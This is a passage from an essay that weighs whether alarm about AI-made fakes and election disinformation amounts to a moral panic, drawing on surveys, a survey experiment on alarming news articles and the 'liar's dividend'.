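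Hostility is the larger difficulty. A technology is not a group, a person or an animal, and those who warn about AI fakes have not settled on a human culprit. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, call the panic about AI an inversion of the classic kind, because its target is an imaginary, all-powerful version of a commercial product and its loudest claims-makers are the people who sell that product. They argue that a company that warns its product could destroy civilisation is also advertising its power.

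That may be true of some warnings, but a warning can benefit the person who gives it and still be correct. Luccioni and LaCroix are also writing mainly about fears of superhuman AI. Some of the hostility they describe in 2026 comes from opposition to data centres, which need not involve any opinion about deepfakes. Activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, and polls found that most Americans opposed building more data centres, which strain local power and water supplies.

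The fear of AI fakes has no folk devil, so it looks more like the swine flu scare of 1976 than the scare about mugging. But it has some of the same claims-makers as a moral panic, and some of them claim more than the evidence supports. Ferrara (2024), in *Charting the landscape of nefarious uses of generative artificial intelligence*, lists past operations that used AI or bots, and says the Russian one in the 2016 American election influenced public opinion and increased polarisation. The later research that Schroeder's group cites detected no effect of the Russian Twitter campaign on opinions.

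### Who expects to be fooled

Worry about fakes is very common in surveys, although the figures depend on the question. Simon and Altay cite a 2024 survey of eight countries in which 84 per cent of people were concerned about the use of AI to make fake content. In a survey of AI researchers, 86 per cent were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

The Reuters Institute's annual *Digital News Report* measures a broader concern, about telling real from fake in online news. In 2024, 59 per cent of people in the countries surveyed were concerned, three points more than the year before, according to the broadcasting trade body IBC. The figure was 81 per cent in South Africa and 72 per cent in the United States, which both held elections that year. In 2025 it was 58 per cent, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Between 2023 and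 2025, AI output went from clumsy pictures to convincing video, while the share of worried people moved from 56 to 58 per cent. Much of this worry must therefore be older than generative AI, or have causes other than the quality of the fakes.

Respondents to the 2025 survey most often named online influencers and national politicians, at 47 per cent each, as the greatest threat for spreading false or misleading information, while 32 per cent named news media and journalists. These groups fit Cohen's description of a folk devil poorly, because they all have plenty of access to the media.

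People who worry about misinformation are often worried on behalf of others. In *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible*, Altay and Acerbi (2023) base that conclusion on two surveys of 300 people each in Britain, which they repeated in the United States. Psychologists call the tendency to think others are more easily influenced than oneself the third-person effect. Simon and Altay mention similar findings about ChatGPT, which Americans thought they would use more critically and ethically than other people would.

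Not everyone can be less gullible than everyone else, so some people must be wrong, but the surveys don't show whether they overrate the danger to others or underrate the danger to themselves. Simon and Altay favour the first explanation, citing an analysis of experiments on more than 194,000 people in 40 countries. The participants were good at spotting false news and, if anything, tended to doubt true news too much. The CSIS experiment suggests the second explanation. People may be good at judging whether a story is plausible but bad at judging whether a face is real, which is a different skill.

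Publicity may add to the worry. In an American survey that Simon and Altay cite, four out of five people had some concern about AI's role in election misinformation, and those who followed more news about AI were more concerned. The news may have worried them, or worried people may seek out such news, and only an experiment can separate the two explanations.

### What alarming articles do

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, ran a survey experiment with 1,790 Americans on 9 May 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. They randomly assigned 596 people to read an article that stressed the dangers of digital disinformation and 590 to read a balanced article. The balanced article described the same studies in nearly the same words but added research showing that disinformation reaches few people and has limited effects.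 A control group of 604 read nothing. Everyone then answered questions on 7-point scales.

| Difference from the control group | Alarming article | Balanced article |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up news is a problem for the country | +0.17 | −0.81 |
| Satisfied with how American democracy works | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Support for restricting false information online, even at a cost to free speech | +0.19 | +0.02 |
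| Support for accepting election results | −0.10 | +0.08 |
| Support for democracy as a system | −0.03 | +0.04 |

Only the first three figures for the alarming article and the first for the balanced one are reliably different from zero. The alarming article made people slightly less content with democracy and slightly more supportive of restrictions, but no less committed to democracy itself. The effects on contentment and restrictions were only just statistically significant. Differences that large would turn up about one time in 25 even if the article had no effect.

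People in the control group already rated the problem at 5.6 out of 7, so the alarming article could not raise the rating much. The balanced article lowered it by more than half a standard deviation, so a few paragraphs about reach were enough to calm many readers for at least a few minutes. The design can't show whether the effect lasted longer, or which article was more accurate.

The study is more useful on official response. Warnings about fakes seem to increase demand for controls on speech, which is one way a panic about disinformation could leave behind a bad law. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect the effect to grow as people see the same warnings repeatedly. They did not test this, and most persuasive effects in the longer experiments on AI faded within months. The study's participants were volunteers from an online panel, younger and poorer than Americans in general.

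### Why 2024 may be a poor guide

The reassuring evidence is now partly out of date. Linzer and Harper (2025) accept in *Countdown to the Midterms* that AI did not cause the catastrophe some people feared in 2024, but write that this "should not be mistaken for stability". AI video with matching speech became easy to make only afterwards, and AI's share of Full Fact's checks tripled in a year. People also use the technology differently now. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) starts from the premise that millions of people ask chatbots about elections as well as using them to make content.

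The warnings may have helped to prevent what they predicted. In February 2024 OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft and other companies signed an accord in Munich to combat deceptive AI in that year's elections. The New Republic's *Stop Overhyping AI Threats* asks whether the attention to AI was a larger threat than AI. But Simon and Altay concede that the alarm may have been beneficial even if it was exaggerated. A quiet year could mean that the danger was small or that people guarded against it.

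Simon and Altay also acknowledge that platforms and AI companies give independent researchers little or shrinking access to data. That weakens their own case, because a finding of few effects is less convincing when researchers can't observe most of what people saw. The same problem affects larger reviews, including one that Martini and Brodersen describe, which was based on more than 1,500 publications and found no robust evidence that disinformation corrodes democracy, especially in richer countries. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch exclude countries at war and those with weak media institutions from their argument, and the Indian lynchings are a reason to take that exclusion seriously.

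Slow effects are even harder to find. Suppose that trust in news photographs fell by half a percentage point a year. Comparing two polls of 1,000 people each can reliably detect a change of about 4.4 points, so it would take almost nine years to detect the fall. By then, many other events could explain it. Simon and Altay accept that the evidence rules out only strong, measurable effects on elections, not subtler ones.

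### Doubting what is real

Fakes can do harm without anyone believing them, if they lead people to doubt genuine evidence. In August 2024 a claim went viral that Kamala Harris's presidential campaign had used AI to fake a photograph of a crowd at an airport. The supposed proof was that the side of the aeroplane did not reflect the crowd. The Atlantic Council (2024) explains that the plane was angled away from the crowd, that thousands of people there had seen the crowd themselves, and that journalists had taken their own photographs.

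Researchers call the benefit wrongdoers get from such doubts the liar's dividend. The more people have heard about deepfakes, the more plausible it sounds to call a genuine video AI-made, and the false warnings in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments suggest that such claims can partly work. Simon and Altay accept that the risk is real but doubt that AI adds much to "plain old lying". They expect partisans to believe a denial that suits them whether or not it blames AI.

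The doubt might spread beyond particular denials. Simon and Altay cite a small German experiment in which people who had seen deepfakes found all types of media less credible, even after the researchers had told them which content was fake. Ferrara (2024), in *What Are The Risks of Living in a GenAI Synthetic Reality?*, imagines people eventually assuming that everything digital is fake and trusting only what they have witnessed themselves. Simon and Altay think it more likely that people will rely more heavily on sources they already trust. That might be an improvement for people who trust the BBC, but less so for those who trust Tommy Robinson.

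General distrust would make it harder to start a panic with a fabricated video, because more viewers would dismiss it. It would also have made it easier to dismiss the genuine video of the attack on Ana Paun. Exaggerated warnings could add to the harm, since Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite several studies in which warnings about disinformation made people doubt true information as well as false.

### What would count against each view

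Simon and Altay are fairly clear about what they would expect to see if the effect were large, such as election results that departed sharply from the polls or strange patterns in turnout. Their argument that demand drives the spread of falsehoods needs a different test for moral panics. It would be strong evidence against the argument if a group that had not worried the public in earlier polls became widely feared after a wave of AI-made posts, with no real incident or established campaign to explain the change. It would also be strong evidence if a minister acted against a group because of a fabrication before anyone had exposed it.

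People who are alarmed about AI fakes need tests that could prove them wrong. Platforms could open their records to outside researchers. If the records showed that AI fakes mostly reached people who already sought out such material, the fear of a flood of fakes would look exaggerated. Researchers could also track whether people believe photographs and videos that journalists have verified. If that belief held steady for a decade in which anyone could make a perfect fake, the argument that fakes destroy trust would be weak. To test the objection that warnings had prevented the harm, researchers would have to compare countries where officials warned often with similar countries where they seldom did.
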